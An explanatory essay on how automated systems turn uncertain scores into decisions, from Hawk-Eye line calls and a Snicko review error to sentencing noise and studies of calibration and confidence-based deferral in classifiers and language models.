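# Confidence Thresholds and Human Deferral in Automated Decisions, and the Difference Between Random and Systematic Error

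## How an uncertain measurement becomes a yes-or-no decision

An automated decision system turns a measurement or a set of records into an action. A computer at a tennis court calls a ball out, police software reports that a photograph matches someone on file, or a benefits agency's program stops a payment because the claim resembles earlier frauds. In each case the system either acts or does not, but the evidence varies in strength and always contains some error. Someone therefore has to decide how strong the evidence must be before the system acts, who should benefit when it is weak, and which cases a person should review.

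Rules like these work fairly well for random error, which varies unpredictably from one measurement to the next, but much less well for systematic error, which shifts the result in the same direction each time. Sport is a convenient first example because the rules are short, the measurement is physical, and many people have watched the systems at work and argued about them.

### One close line call

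In the fourth set of the 2007 Wimbledon men's final, Rafael Nadal hit a ball that landed close to Roger Federer's baseline, and the officials called it out. Nadal challenged the call, so it was referred to Hawk-Eye, a system that tracks the ball with cameras. Hawk-Eye put the ball in by one millimetre. The umpire changed the call, and Federer asked whether the machine could be turned off. *You cannot be serious!* (2008), by the sociologists Collins and Evans, uses this call as the central example in a study of how such systems present uncertainty to the public.

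Hawk-Eye's *Electronic Line Calling Technology* (2016) describes how the system uses camera images to make a line call. Up to ten cameras around the court film the ball. In each image, the software finds the two-dimensional position of the ball's centre. This position defines a line of sight from the camera along which the ball must lie, and the system triangulates the ball's position in space by finding where the lines from two or more cameras meet. The software repeats this for every frame, joins the resulting points into a single curve that represents the ball's flight, and uses the curve to calculate which patch of court the ball touched.

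The system has to calculate the patch because its cameras record so little of the bounce. Wimbledon's 2025 installation had about 12 cameras around each court, running at 340 frames a second, according to Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025). A ball travelling at 150 miles an hour, the speed of the fastest serves, covers about 20 centimetres between frames. It touches the ground for less than a hundredth of a second, so a camera records at most three or four frames of the contact.

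The ball also changes shape and moves while it is on the ground, according to the ELC (electronic line calling) Authorisation Body's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026), the procedure tennis's governing bodies use to test and classify these systems. A ball flattens as it lands, and the faster it comes down, the larger the area it touches, so a fast ball may touch a line that a slower one would have missed. It also slides or rolls, so it leaves the ground at a different place from where it landed. How far it slides depends on its angle, speed and spin and on the surface.

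Hawk-Eye also has to infer where the ball bounced relative to the line, because it first locates the bounce in the coordinates of the court. The Conversation's *A Hawk-Eye for detail* calls this a "secondary" measurement, which has to be far more accurate than one taken directly from the line. The line Hawk-Eye uses is part of a computer model of the court. Collins and Evans point out that on the actual grass, neither the edge of the paint nor the edge of a furry ball is definite to a millimetre.

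These steps produce the distance between the outer edge of the line and the nearest part of the contact patch, counted as negative when the two overlap. For Nadal's ball, that distance is minus one millimetre. A line call must be either "in" or "out", so the system calls the ball "out" if the distance is above zero and "in" if it is not.

Collins and Evans write that "a decision is not a measurement" and call the step from measurement to decision digitization. This step discards information. A ball one millimetre in and a ball half a metre in get the same ruling, although a tiny error would have reversed the first ruling and no plausible error would have reversed the second. The on-court ruling on the Federer call carried no qualification. But Hawk-Eye's makers, in a published explanation that Collins and Evans quote, accepted that the system could not prove conclusively that the ball was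 one millimetre in, and argued only that this was likely.

### Five terms, and two other systems

A decision's *score* is the number it is based on, here the distance. The *threshold* is the score at which the system's action changes, here zero. In live line calling, the action is calling "out", and the system makes no call when a ball is good. A *false positive* is therefore an "out" call on a ball that touched the line, and a *false negative* is a missing call on a ball that missed it. If Hawk-Eye was wrong about Nadal's shot, the error was a false negative.

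The *base rate* is the share of all cases that really are what the system is looking for, such as the share of bounces in tennis that are out. It depends heavily on which cases one counts. Luke Aggas, then Hawk-Eye's director of tennis, said in 2015 that players who challenged a call were right only about 30% of the time, a figure Ingenia repeats. Players challenge the doubtful calls, so the figure doesn't apply to all line calls. Base rates matter because a system that seldom errs can still raise more false alarms than true ones when the thing it looks for is rare.

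A score can also be a probability instead of a distance, and it is converted into a decision in the same way. Under cricket's leg before wicket rule, a batsman is out if his leg stopped a ball that would otherwise have hit the stumps behind him. Because the ball never reached the stumps, Hawk-Eye extends its path beyond the leg. Collins and Evans report that Hawk-Eye's patent application describes a hit-or-miss decision that depends on whether the probability of the ball hitting the stumps is above a given threshold.

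It works the same way when the subject is a person. A face search compares one photograph with many on file. A fraud flag marks a benefits or insurance claim as suspicious.

| Term | Line call | Face search | Fraud flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | Distance between the contact patch and the line | Similarity between the new photograph and one on file | Estimate of how likely the claim is to be fraudulent |
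| Threshold | Zero, the outer edge of the line | Similarity at which the software reports a possible match | Estimate at which the agency holds the claim |
| False positive | "Out" on a ball that touched the line | A reported match with the wrong person | A hold on an honest claim |
| False negative | Silence on a ball that missed the line | No match, though the right person is on file | Payment of a fraudulent claim |
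| Base rate | Share of bounces that are out | Share of compared pairs that show the same person | Share of claims that are fraudulent |

The three are less alike than they look in the table. In tennis, the rules set the threshold at the edge of the line, and the score is in millimetres, which mean the same to everyone. In face recognition, the supplier or the user has to choose the threshold, and a similarity of 0.8 between two photographs means little until someone has checked how often pairs with that score show the same person. Base rates also differ. A search through a million photographs makes a million comparisons, and hardly any of them can be true matches. A false positive in tennis loses a player a point, but elsewhere it may lead to an arrest or the loss of a month's income.

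### When the case is close

Collins and Evans ask what tennis should do with a call in which the system's confidence, meaning the probability it attaches to its own answer being right, falls below some level such as 99%. The authorities could always rule such balls in, or always out. They could settle them by lot, have the players replay the point, or let the umpire keep the final say, with the confidence figure as a guide. Designers of other systems face much the same choice, and it comes down to four options:

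- Decide anyway, which gives a quick answer in every case and suits settings where a mistake is cheap or delay is expensive.
- Favour one side by a rule fixed in advance, so that the less harmful of the two possible mistakes becomes the more common one.
- Hand the case to a person, who may have information or judgement that the score leaves out.
- Look again, with a repeat or a better measurement, to reduce the doubt before anyone rules.

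Tennis already uses several of these, often in combination. Live line calling makes a call however close the ball is, so a ball out by a millimetre gets the same call as one out by a metre. Where human line judges still work, Grand Slam Tennis' *2026 Official Grand Slam Rule Book* (2026) forbids the chair umpire to overrule them on a close ball. To change a "good" call to "out", the umpire must have seen a space between the ball and the line. This favours the original call, so it doesn't consistently favour either player.

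Tennis Canada's *Review Electronic Line Calling Procedures for Players* (2026), written for its junior national championships, has a similar fallback, under which the original call stands if the system cannot determine the answer. On the men's professional tour, the chair umpire may make a call that the system fails to make, but must have the point replayed if unsure, according to the tennis site Open Court. Replaying the point creates a new event and does not show where the disputed ball landed.

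### Decision aids and decision-makers

A decision aid gives information to an official, who then rules, whereas a decision-maker's output is itself the ruling. In practice, they differ in whether a person who disagrees with the output may rule otherwise.

At a match in Dubai in 2007, the officials had to accept Hawk-Eye's answer even though the mark on the court seemed to contradict it. Mikhail Youzhny challenged an "out" call against him, and the ball was counted as in because Hawk-Eye showed it touching the line. In a press report reproduced by Collins and Evans, his opponent, Nadal, recalled telling the umpire that the mark was plainly outside, and the umpire replying, "I know." Youzhny agreed that the ball had looked out.

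A system can be a decision-maker even if people consult it only now and then. The ELC Authorisation Body separates review systems, which rule on a selected bounce after the point has ended, from "live" systems, which call every "out" ball almost at once. The body's application form describes a review system as an aid to the umpire, but under Tennis Canada's rules the result of a review is final and nobody can appeal it, so the system decides the call on every ball it reviews.

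Collins and Evans compare this authority with that of the bails in cricket, two small sticks that rest on top of the stumps. In the game, the ball counts as having hit the wicket only if a bail falls. When a ball brushes a stump and the bails stay on, players call it bad luck, and nobody says the bails were inaccurate. They suggest that line calling could work the same way if its output came to define "in" and "out". That would end arguments, but it would not make the measurement any better. Human officials' decisions were final in this way before the machines were introduced. The Grand Slam Tennis rules make on-court officials' findings about what happened binding on the players and even on the tournament referee, whether or not those findings are correct.

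In 2026, live line calling makes the decisions at three of tennis's four Grand Slam tournaments. The ATP, which runs the men's professional tour, replaced line judges with it across the tour from 2025. Players at Wimbledon cannot challenge its calls (Reuters, *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology*, 2026). This year's changes affect only how people learn of a ruling. Wimbledon added visual signals for "out" and "fault" to its scoreboards, and the US Open added red lights to the net posts in its two largest stadiums (Dickson, *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*, 2026).

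People still supervise these systems. Ingenia reports that at Wimbledon a Review Official, a qualified umpire, watches the tracking and camera feeds for each court and can advise the chair umpire if something unexpected happens. The official's job is to notice when the system has stopped working properly, not to give a second opinion on a ball that the system has placed a millimetre out.

Video review is the main decision aid in the sport. All England Club's *Celebrating 100 Days to Go Until The Championships 2026* (2026) announced it for six courts at Wimbledon, where players may ask for a review of certain judgement calls by the chair umpire, such as whether the ball bounced twice or touched a player. The umpire uses the footage to decide whether to uphold or overturn the original call. The US Open and the Australian Open already had such reviews, according to The Indian Express' *Wimbledon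 joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026). Wimbledon uses both arrangements on the same court. A machine can make a line call by comparing a distance with zero. No such simple measurement settles whether one player hindered another, which is probably why a person still rules on it.

The French Open is the exception and kept its human line judges for 2026, according to Sky Sports' *French Open will retain human line judges for 2026*. It is played on clay, the only surface on which the rules let the chair umpire inspect the mark left by the ball. The mark helps the umpire decide without electronics, but it can also be inaccurate. The ELC Authorisation Body warns that clay particles can push their neighbours aside, leaving a mark larger than the area the ball touched.

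Outside sport, the same software can either aid a decision or make it. A face match is an aid if an officer has to compare the photographs before acting, but it makes the decision if it opens a gate or keeps it shut. A fraud score is an aid if it moves a claim up a caseworker's pile, because the caseworker still has to decide. If the same score stops the payment automatically, the software has made the decision, and any human judgement comes afterwards, on appeal.

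## Random error, systematic error and blunders

Hawk-Eye's call on Nadal's ball could have been wrong for several unrelated reasons. The cameras might have misplaced the bounce by a few millimetres, as they do in one direction or another on every bounce. The computer's model of the court might have had the baseline slightly too far back, which would have made balls landing just long more likely to be called in all afternoon. Or an operator might have loaded the settings for a different court. Nobody has shown that any of these happened, but each would need a different remedy. More measurements would reduce the scatter from bounce to bounce, but they wouldn't correct a misplaced baseline. Someone would have to find that error by checking the model against the real line. Only a check on the operator would catch the wrong settings.

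### The two parts of a measurement error

The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), which publishes the international vocabulary of measurement science, defines systematic error as the part of a measurement error that stays constant or changes predictably across repeated measurements, and random error as the part that varies unpredictably. The two add up to the whole error.

Random error is the difference between one reading and the average of an endless series of repeat readings, so it is generally assumed to average zero over the series. Systematic error is the difference between that average and the true value, or the best available substitute for the true value, such as a reading from a far better instrument. Suppose a ball lands 10 mm beyond the line, and endless repeat readings of that distance would average 15 mm. A single reading of 12 mm has a systematic error of plus 5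 mm and a random error of minus 3 mm, so it is 2 mm too long.

Repeating a measurement and looking at the spread gives an estimate of random error. Systematic error doesn't show up in the spread, so finding it requires some independent knowledge of the right answer.

A systematic error can vary in size, as ball marks do. On clay, the mark can be larger than the area the ball touched. On a hard court it can be smaller, according to the ELC Authorisation Body, because the pressure needed to leave a mark may build up only after the ball has landed. On clay, an umpire who trusted the marks would tend to call some "out" balls in, and on a hard court, some "in" balls out. The error changes with the surface, but anyone who knows the surface can predict its direction.

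Collins and Evans base their account of the remedies on this difference in predictability. People can sometimes work out what causes a systematic error, predict its effect and compensate for it. They cannot compensate for a random error, because they do not know which way the next one will go, but they can estimate its typical size and take that into account when deciding how much confidence a measurement deserves. People can correct a systematic error only if they have found it, and JCGM notes that both the error and its causes may be unknown.

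These definitions suit numbers better than categories. A diagnosis or a face match has no millimetres to subtract. IUPAC's *systematic examination error*, an entry in the international chemistry union's dictionary of terms, extends the idea to such results. In its example the right answer is B, and two sets of 29 examinations give these results:

| Answer | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| B (correct) | 8 | 16 |
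| C | 9 | 9 |
| D | 8 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

The wrong answers C and E are systematic errors because they recur when the examination is repeated. D appeared eight times and then stopped appearing, as a random error would. The draft fourth edition of ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026) has a new chapter on results of this kind and keeps separate entries for systematic and random error.

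### What averaging removes

A common measure of total error is the mean squared error, which is the average of the squared errors. Let *b* be the systematic error and *e* the random error of a single reading. The squared error is then (*b* + *e*)², or *b*² + 2*be* + *e*². Over many readings *e* averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *e*² is the variance, written *s*², and its square root *s* is the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. This leaves:

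mean squared error = *b*² + *s*²

Using the formula requires a value for *s*. In 2008, Hawk-Eye's website gave the system's mean error as 3.6 mm. Collins and Evans treat this as the average distance by which the system misses, in any direction. If the errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the standard deviation is about 1.25 times that average, or 4.5 mm. The system would then misplace about one bounce in twenty by more than 9 mm.

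Collins and Evans present this as an illustration because they had no data on how the errors were distributed. They also had to assume that Hawk-Eye had no systematic error, which a mean error alone cannot show. A system that placed every ball exactly 3.6 mm too long would have the same mean error but no random error.

The official accuracy test had a similar weakness at the time. The rules that Collins and Evans quote allowed an average discrepancy of up to 5 mm on any one line and a single discrepancy of up to 10 mm, in either direction. The rules also excused wrong calls on balls within 5 mm of the line's outer edge. A system that placed every ball 4 mm too long would have met all three conditions.

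More recent figures are lower but hard to compare. Hawk-Eye's 2016 description of its technology gives a mean error of 2.6 mm, measured against a high-speed camera on the playing surface in tests from 2006. Tennisnerd's *New electronic line calling at Wimbledon*, a blog post on the 2025 tournament, reports that the company now promises a 2.2 mm margin of error. The standard deviation is about 2.8 mm if that figure is a mean error, and smaller if it is a limit within which most errors fall. The examples below keep the 4.5 mm figure, because a different starting value would change the results in millimetres but not the proportions by which averaging shrinks the random part of the error.

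Suppose *n* separate systems track the same bounce and someone averages their readings. If their random errors are independent and each has variance *s*², the variances add, so the sum of the readings has variance *ns*². Dividing the sum by *n* divides its variance by *n*², which leaves *s*²/*n*. With nine systems, the standard deviation falls to a third, from 4.5 mm to 1.5 mm.

Readings of the same event are seldom fully independent. The same gust of wind may shake all the cameras, or the same shadow may fall across the court. The correlation *r* measures how closely the errors move together, from 0 for independent errors to 1 for identical ones. Each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs of readings now adds *rs*² to the variance of the sum. Dividing by *n*² as before gives:

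variance of the average = *s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With nine readings and a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 3.4 mm, more than twice the figure for independent readings. Extra readings shrink only the second term in the bracket, so even an unlimited number would leave a standard deviation of 3.2 mm.

If every reading also has a systematic error of 5 mm in the same direction, the average has it too. The last column of the table shows the square root of the mean squared error, which includes both this offset and the random part.

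| Readings averaged | Standard deviation of the random part | Total error with a 5 mm offset |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.5 mm | 6.7 mm |
| Nine, correlated at 0.5 | 3.4 mm | 6.0 mm |
| Nine, independent | 1.5 mm | 5.2 mm |
| Unlimited, correlated at 0.5 | 3.2 mm | 5.9 mm |
| Unlimited, independent | 0 mm | 5.0 mm |

Averaging nine independent readings removes two-thirds of the random error but less than a quarter of the total error. It may also make people too sure of the result, because averages of nine readings would agree closely with one another while all being about 5 mm wrong.

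Diet surveys have the same problem. *Types of Measurement Error*, from the US National Cancer Institute's Epidemiology and Genomics Research Program, states that repeat measures cannot reduce systematic error in people's reports of their own diets. Someone who leaves snacks out of their first food diary will probably leave them out of later ones too.

### Which repeats count

Both definitions depend on what counts as a repeat. The draft vocabulary lists three sets of conditions for repeating a measurement. Under repeatability conditions, the same operator uses the same instrument in the same place within a short time. Under reproducibility conditions, the places, operators and instruments differ. Intermediate conditions lie between these, for example one laboratory's work over several months. A definition in Sõnaveeb's *systematic error of measurement, systematic error, bias*, an entry in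 an Estonian terminology database, uses repeatability conditions, the narrowest of the three. It defines systematic error as the average of infinitely many measurements under those conditions, minus the true value. The same error can be random under wider conditions.

Suppose a league has a tracking system in each of its 20 stadiums, and a different crew aligns the cameras in each. In one stadium, a misaligned camera makes every ball appear 3 mm too long all season, which is a systematic error for anyone who plays there. In another, the balls may appear 2 mm too short. Across the league, nobody can predict the offset of a stadium they haven't checked, and the offsets largely cancel out, so the league's statisticians would class them as random error.

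The correlation formula also applies here. Suppose that half of the variance across the league comes from camera alignment and half from the scatter of single readings. The errors of two readings from the same stadium then correlate at 0.5. If the error of a single reading has a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, the average error of nine readings from one stadium has a standard deviation of 3.4 mm, compared with 1.5 mm for one reading from each of nine stadiums.

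A good average across the league is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on any one court. When the International Tennis Federation announced that Bolt6, a rival to Hawk-Eye, had passed its evaluation, it recommended testing every such system in the stadium where it will be used before the tournament begins (*Bolt6 Completes Evaluation for Live Electronic Line-Calling Systems*, 2023).

A harsh examiner takes five marks off every exam script. For her candidates this is a systematic error, and asking her to mark the scripts again would not help them. The exam board employs hundreds of examiners, some harsh and some lenient, and hands out the scripts at random. For the board, her harshness is part of the random scatter in the marks, and the average mark may be about right. A candidate can escape the error by having a second examiner mark the script, and the board can reduce it by comparing her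 average with her colleagues' and adjusting her marks.

Knowledge can also move an error from one class to the other. Iowa State University points out that the boundary depends largely on what people know, since random error is essentially the part they can't explain. According to Collins and Evans, Hawk-Eye's makers argue that a fast ball can touch the line, skid, and leave the ground so far beyond it that people see it as out. Among all line calls, these mistakes would seem random, but someone who knows about the skid can pick out the fast, low balls that just catch the line and find that nearly all the mistakes on them are in the same direction.

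An error is therefore random or systematic only relative to a particular set of repeats, and people should name that set before they choose a remedy. Widening the set helps only if the cause of the error varies within it. Adding more stadiums doesn't help, for example, if they all run the same faulty software. Errors that cancel out on average can also still affect individuals. If one candidate gets five marks too few and another gets five too many, the board's average is correct, but both grades may be wrong.

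### Noise between people

This last point is central to *Noise* (2021), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management scholar Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. They use "noise" for unwanted variation between judgements that ought to be the same, such as the sentences that different judges would give the same defendant. They divide it into three kinds:

- Level noise is the difference between people's averages, as when one judge is harsher than another across all cases.
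- Pattern noise is the difference in how people respond to particular cases. A judge who is lenient overall may be severe with fraudsters.
- Occasion noise is the difference between one person's judgements of the same case at different times, for instance before and after a bad night's sleep.

The squares of these components add up, as the squares of systematic error and spread do in the formula for mean squared error. The book's main example is a 1981 study in which 208 US federal judges set sentences for the same 16 hypothetical cases. The average sentence was seven years. Level noise and pattern noise each had a standard deviation of 2.4 years. The pattern figure includes occasion noise, because each judge saw each case only once. The combined standard deviation was 3.4 years, the square root of 2.4² + 2.4². Two judges picked at random would differ by nearly four years, on average, in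 their sentences for the same defendant.

Once a court has assigned a judge, much of this noise becomes systematic error for the defendant. The judge's general harshness and settled dislikes are then fixed, and only the occasion noise still varies unpredictably. If the same judge reconsidered the case on several days, averaging the decisions would remove some of the occasion noise but leave the effects of harshness and dislikes. Averaging the views of several judges would reduce all three kinds of noise.

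A serious objection to the book's account is that it counts disagreement as error. To measure noise, the book recommends giving many people the same cases and recording how far their answers differ. This method is practical because an organisation can use it without knowing the right answers. But the spread measures error only if each case has one right answer. Two judges may disagree about how much weight deterrence deserves, and the law may leave that choice to them. Making them agree would replace a range of defensible views with a single view. If that view were too harsh, every defendant would suffer the same systematic error.

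The authors partly anticipate this by limiting their claim to unwanted variation, and they accept that film critics, for example, should differ. They can also reply that a prison term shouldn't depend on which judge happens to be free. That reply is convincing for fingerprint comparisons and insurance premiums, where there is a correct answer. In sentencing, it shows that letting the term depend on chance is unfair, but it doesn't show which judge is wrong.

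### A blunder in Adelaide

Random and systematic errors occur while a procedure is running as intended, whereas a blunder is a one-off failure of the procedure itself. For example, The Next Web (2025) reported that someone switched off the ball tracking by mistake at Wimbledon in 2025. A well-documented blunder occurred at a cricket match later that year.

On 17 December 2025, England were playing Australia in Adelaide in the third Test of the Ashes, the two countries' long-running series. The Australian batter Alex Carey had scored 72 when he swung at a ball from Josh Tongue and the wicketkeeper caught it. Carey was out if the ball had touched the bat. The umpire, Ahsan Raza, ruled him not out, and England asked for a review.

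The review relied on Snicko, which plots the sound from a microphone near the stumps alongside a frame-by-frame replay. A spike just as the ball passes the bat suggests that they touched. Roller (2025) reports in *England have review reinstated after technology failure on Carey appeal* that there was a clear spike this time, but it came several frames before the ball reached the bat. The television umpire, Chris Gaffaney, concluded that the bat had not made the sound and upheld the decision. Carey went on to score 106.

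After play, Carey said he thought he had hit the ball. BBG Sports, which supplies Snicko, took full responsibility. Sky Sports' *Snicko operator admits mistake led to incorrect Alex Carey not out decision* (2025) reported the company's explanation that the operator must have selected the wrong microphone, the one at the bowler's end of the pitch. The company inferred this from Carey's admission, according to its statement quoted in Wisden's *Alex Carey gets a reprieve from Snicko during his maiden Test century*. But Carey was not certain. He spoke of "a feather or some sort of noise" and said he would probably have asked for a review if the umpire had given him out. The explanation is still plausible, because the wrong microphone would account for both the clear spike and its odd timing.

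Snicko also has an ordinary timing error, which officials already allow for. In the first Test, the umpires gave England's Jamie Smith out although the spike did not line up with the ball passing the bat, and officials explained that sound and picture could be up to two frames apart. The day after Carey's reprieve, Smith was out again on a spike one frame late, which Roller (2025) described in *'Snicko needs to be sacked'* as within the accepted margin. Engineers could correct a constant gap by shifting the sound to match the picture, but a varying gap leaves officials to accept any spike within the margin.

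That allowance did not cover the error in Carey's review, because choosing the wrong microphone put the spike far outside it. The size of the mismatch was a clue that something had gone wrong with the system, but Gaffaney read it as evidence about the ball. Michael Atherton, a former England captain, told Sky Sports that Gaffaney could hardly have done otherwise, because he needed to be certain before he overturned the original ruling.

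The match referee, Jeff Crowe, gave England their review back the next morning, as cricket's playing conditions allow when a technology failure prevents a review from being properly concluded. He did not reverse the decision on Carey, who had added 34 runs after it. SA Cricket Magazine reported that Todd Greenberg, the chief executive of Cricket Australia, counted two human errors: the umpire's original ruling and the failure of the technology meant to catch it.

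Several former players wanted a better system. Former Australia captain Ricky Ponting said that umpires could not trust Snicko and that other countries used better technology. At the time, the International Cricket Council had approved one alternative, UltraEdge. In October 2026 a newer system, Sonic, gained approval for India's tour of New Zealand after testing and independent assessment, according to Rediff's *India-New Zealand series to debut DRS's new 'Sonic' technology* (2026). A more precise system could narrow the usual gap between sound and picture, but it would not prevent this kind of blunder unless it also checked which microphone was in use.

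It is also hard to tell from one incident whether a failure is a one-off. England's bowling coach said the team had been worried about Snicko all series, and the former England bowler Steven Finn counted three or four incidents. If the operator had chosen the wrong microphone at every review, the mistimed spikes would have been a systematic error, and engineers could have looked for a pattern in them. A record of the microphone used for each review would show whether the error was a one-off or systematic.

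## What a confidence figure says and what it leaves out

Anyone who knows the typical size of a system's random errors can work out how confident to be in one of its rulings. Suppose Hawk-Eye measures a ball as 3 mm in, and its errors follow a bell curve with the standard deviation of 4.5 mm used earlier. The ball was out only if the system placed it more than 3 mm too far in, which is an error of more than two-thirds of a standard deviation. About 25% of errors on a bell curve are that large in that direction, so the probability that the ball was in is about 75%. This calculation assumes that every true position near the line was equally likely before the measurement, which is reasonable over a few millimetres. The same calculation gives 59% confidence for Nadal's ball, which was measured 1 mm in. For 99% confidence, the ball would have to be measured about 10.5 mm in.

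Now suppose that the computer's model of the court is slightly wrong, so the device reads every ball 5 mm too far in. When it reads 3 mm in, the best estimate of the ball's position is 2 mm out. The ball touched the line only if random error pushed the reading outward by at least 2 mm, and the probability of that is about 33%. The device would still report 75%, because neither the reading nor the spread of its random errors shows the offset.

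| Measured distance inside the line | Reported confidence that the ball was in | True probability with a 5 mm offset |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mm | 59% | 19% |
| 3 mm | 75% | 33% |
| 5 mm | 87% | 50% |
| 10 mm | 99% | 87% |
| 15 mm | over 99.9% | 99% |

Averaging nine independent readings would make this worse. If the average were 3 mm in, the reported confidence would rise to 98%, but the true probability would fall to 9%.

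The calculation also requires a well-tested error distribution. The International Tennis Federation told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces, about a tenth of them within 5 mm of the line. A hundred bounces are enough to reveal a 5 mm offset on the test court, but a dozen close ones are too few to check the confidence figures. If the system made twelve calls at 75% confidence, anywhere from six to twelve correct would be consistent with that figure.

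The standard deviation of the error may differ between shots. Collins and Evans suspect that errors are larger along the path of a fast ball. If so, using one figure for every shot would give too much confidence on serves and too little on lobs. Collins and Evans quote Paul Hawkins, Hawk-Eye's inventor, who said in 2006 that its cricket predictions were mostly accurate to within 5 mm, but only to within 20 mm when the ball hit the batsman just after bouncing.

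### Confidence from classifiers and language models

Many automated decisions come from a classifier, a program that learns to sort cases into categories from examples that already carry the right answer, or *label*. For each new case, it calculates a number for every category and rescales the numbers so that they add up to 1. The largest rescaled number is its confidence. This procedure doesn't ensure that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, so designers often adjust the figures afterwards, using cases whose answers they know. An adjustment that works on those cases may not work on others.

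Users can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways. They can ask it to state a percentage with its answer, or ask the same question many times and count how often the same answer comes back, which researchers call self-consistency. A language model generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word, so users who can see the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer can also use those, much as with a classifier.

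A stated percentage is the easiest of these to obtain, and users can get one from almost any model. But it is itself generated text. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *ConfidenceBench* that it may partly reflect the wording of the request and the model's habit of following instructions, as well as its uncertainty.

### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a system is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To check this, researchers group answers with similar confidence, compare each group's average confidence with its share of correct answers, and average the gaps.

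*Ranking* is a separate property. A system ranks its answers well if the answers it gives with higher confidence are more often right. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means that every right answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

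A system can be well calibrated but bad at ranking its answers by how likely they are to be right, or the reverse. If it is right 80% of the time and attaches 80% to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the figure to pick out the doubtful answers. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point with a similar constant confidence. A system that gives 99% to every right answer and 98% to every wrong one ranks them perfectly but is badly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found a milder case of this in several open language models, whose output probabilities separated right from wrong answers well but did not match their accuracy.

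Poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. With enough checked answers, a designer can replace each confidence figure with the accuracy observed at that figure. The new figures match actual accuracy more closely, but the change adds no information about which answers are wrong, so it does not fix poor ranking.

An insurer needs good calibration to estimate how many of its automatic refusals are mistaken, and good ranking to pick out its weakest decisions for a person to review.

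Some published scores combine calibration with the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. ConfidenceBench gave 15 language models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower scores are better. Someone who guessed at random among four options and always stated 25% would be perfectly calibrated but would score 0.1875, because their stated confidence would be the same for right and wrong answers. Five models did worse than that. The scores ranged from 0.103, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367, for Google's smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

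ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. Its score differs from that of Claude Opus 4.6 by too little to show in three decimal places, so this is weak evidence. The five models that did worse than an honest guesser are a better reason to test confidence separately from accuracy.

### When low confidence fails to find the mistakes

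Bailo (2026), in *System Switch*, tested whether confidence can identify the decisions that most need a second opinion. Nine small decision models, none of them trained for the video game Doom, answered 600 questions about what the player should do next in the game, such as attack an enemy, collect an item or go to the exit. Bailo took the 30% of each model's answers that had the lowest confidence and replaced them with answers from a larger, slower model that reasons before it answers. He compared the result with replacing 30% of the answers at random.

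| Model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy after replacing the least confident 30% | Gain over random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev 9B | 60% | 0.61 | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 0.60 | 60% | −2 points |
| Laya (base version) | 56% | 0.89 | 75% | +15 points |

Kev 9B and Strands Decider were the most accurate of the nine, but for them, using confidence to choose which answers to replace worked no better than choosing at random. Laya started with lower accuracy but ended well ahead, close to the 76% that a perfect choice would have given.

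Laya's confidence was useful because it was high on questions where the correct answer was to fight, 98% of which the model got right, and low on questions where the correct answer was to leave, all of which it got wrong. Among questions of the same type, it hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. Kev 9B and Strands Decider did much better within each type, at 0.74 and 0.77, but their confidence figures were not comparable across types. A designer could not simply set a separate threshold for each type, because Bailo defined the types by the correct answer, which is unknown when the model decides.

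These gains come from one researcher's study of one game, and their sizes are less certain than the pattern. When Bailo shuffled the order of the answer options, Laya's gain fell to 7 points, while Strands Decider still gained nothing. Across both orders, models with a higher AUROC tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of 0.87.

*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives a general condition for when a higher threshold helps. With a threshold of 60%, a system's accuracy is a weighted average of its accuracy on cases with confidence between 60% and 80% and its accuracy on cases at 80% or above. Raising the threshold to 80% removes the lower band, so it reduces accuracy only if that band was the more accurate. If no band of cases is more accurate than the cases above it, accuracy never falls as the threshold rises. Doku calls a band that breaks this condition an inversion zone.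 The condition concerns how confidence ranks cases, so a badly calibrated system can meet it.

Doku acknowledges that the mathematics is simple, and the paper is more useful for explaining why the condition fails. Doku distinguishes missing data, such as a new customer's lack of history, from missing context, such as a change in customers' tastes since the system learned them. In an experiment with film ratings, the software's confidence depended on how many earlier ratings it had. For new users, leaving out the least confident predictions steadily reduced the error. When the software used older ratings to predict later ones, the typical error fell from 1.027 to 1.021 rating points with the least confident 10% of predictions left out, but rose to 1.035 with 25% left out. The error rose at three of the five steps, as often as when Doku left out predictions at random. A long record of old ratings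 gave the software high confidence but did not show whether someone's taste had changed.

A different confidence signal worked better. Doku trained five versions of the software from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as low confidence. The error then fell from 1.024 to 1.001, apart from one small rise.

Even when confidence scores rank cases well, they may leave few for the system to decide. In Doku's medical experiment, software assigned each of 10,000 hospital cases to one of 12 care pathways and was right 35% of the time. Accuracy among the cases that passed the confidence threshold rose with every increase in the threshold and reached 98.6% at the highest, but only about 90 cases (0.9%) passed it. At a lower threshold, the software could decide 8% of the cases with 86% accuracy.

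### Confident errors

Self-consistency has the same limit as averaging. It can expose mistakes that vary between attempts, but if a language model makes the same mistake every time, its answers agree and the wrong answer looks certain.

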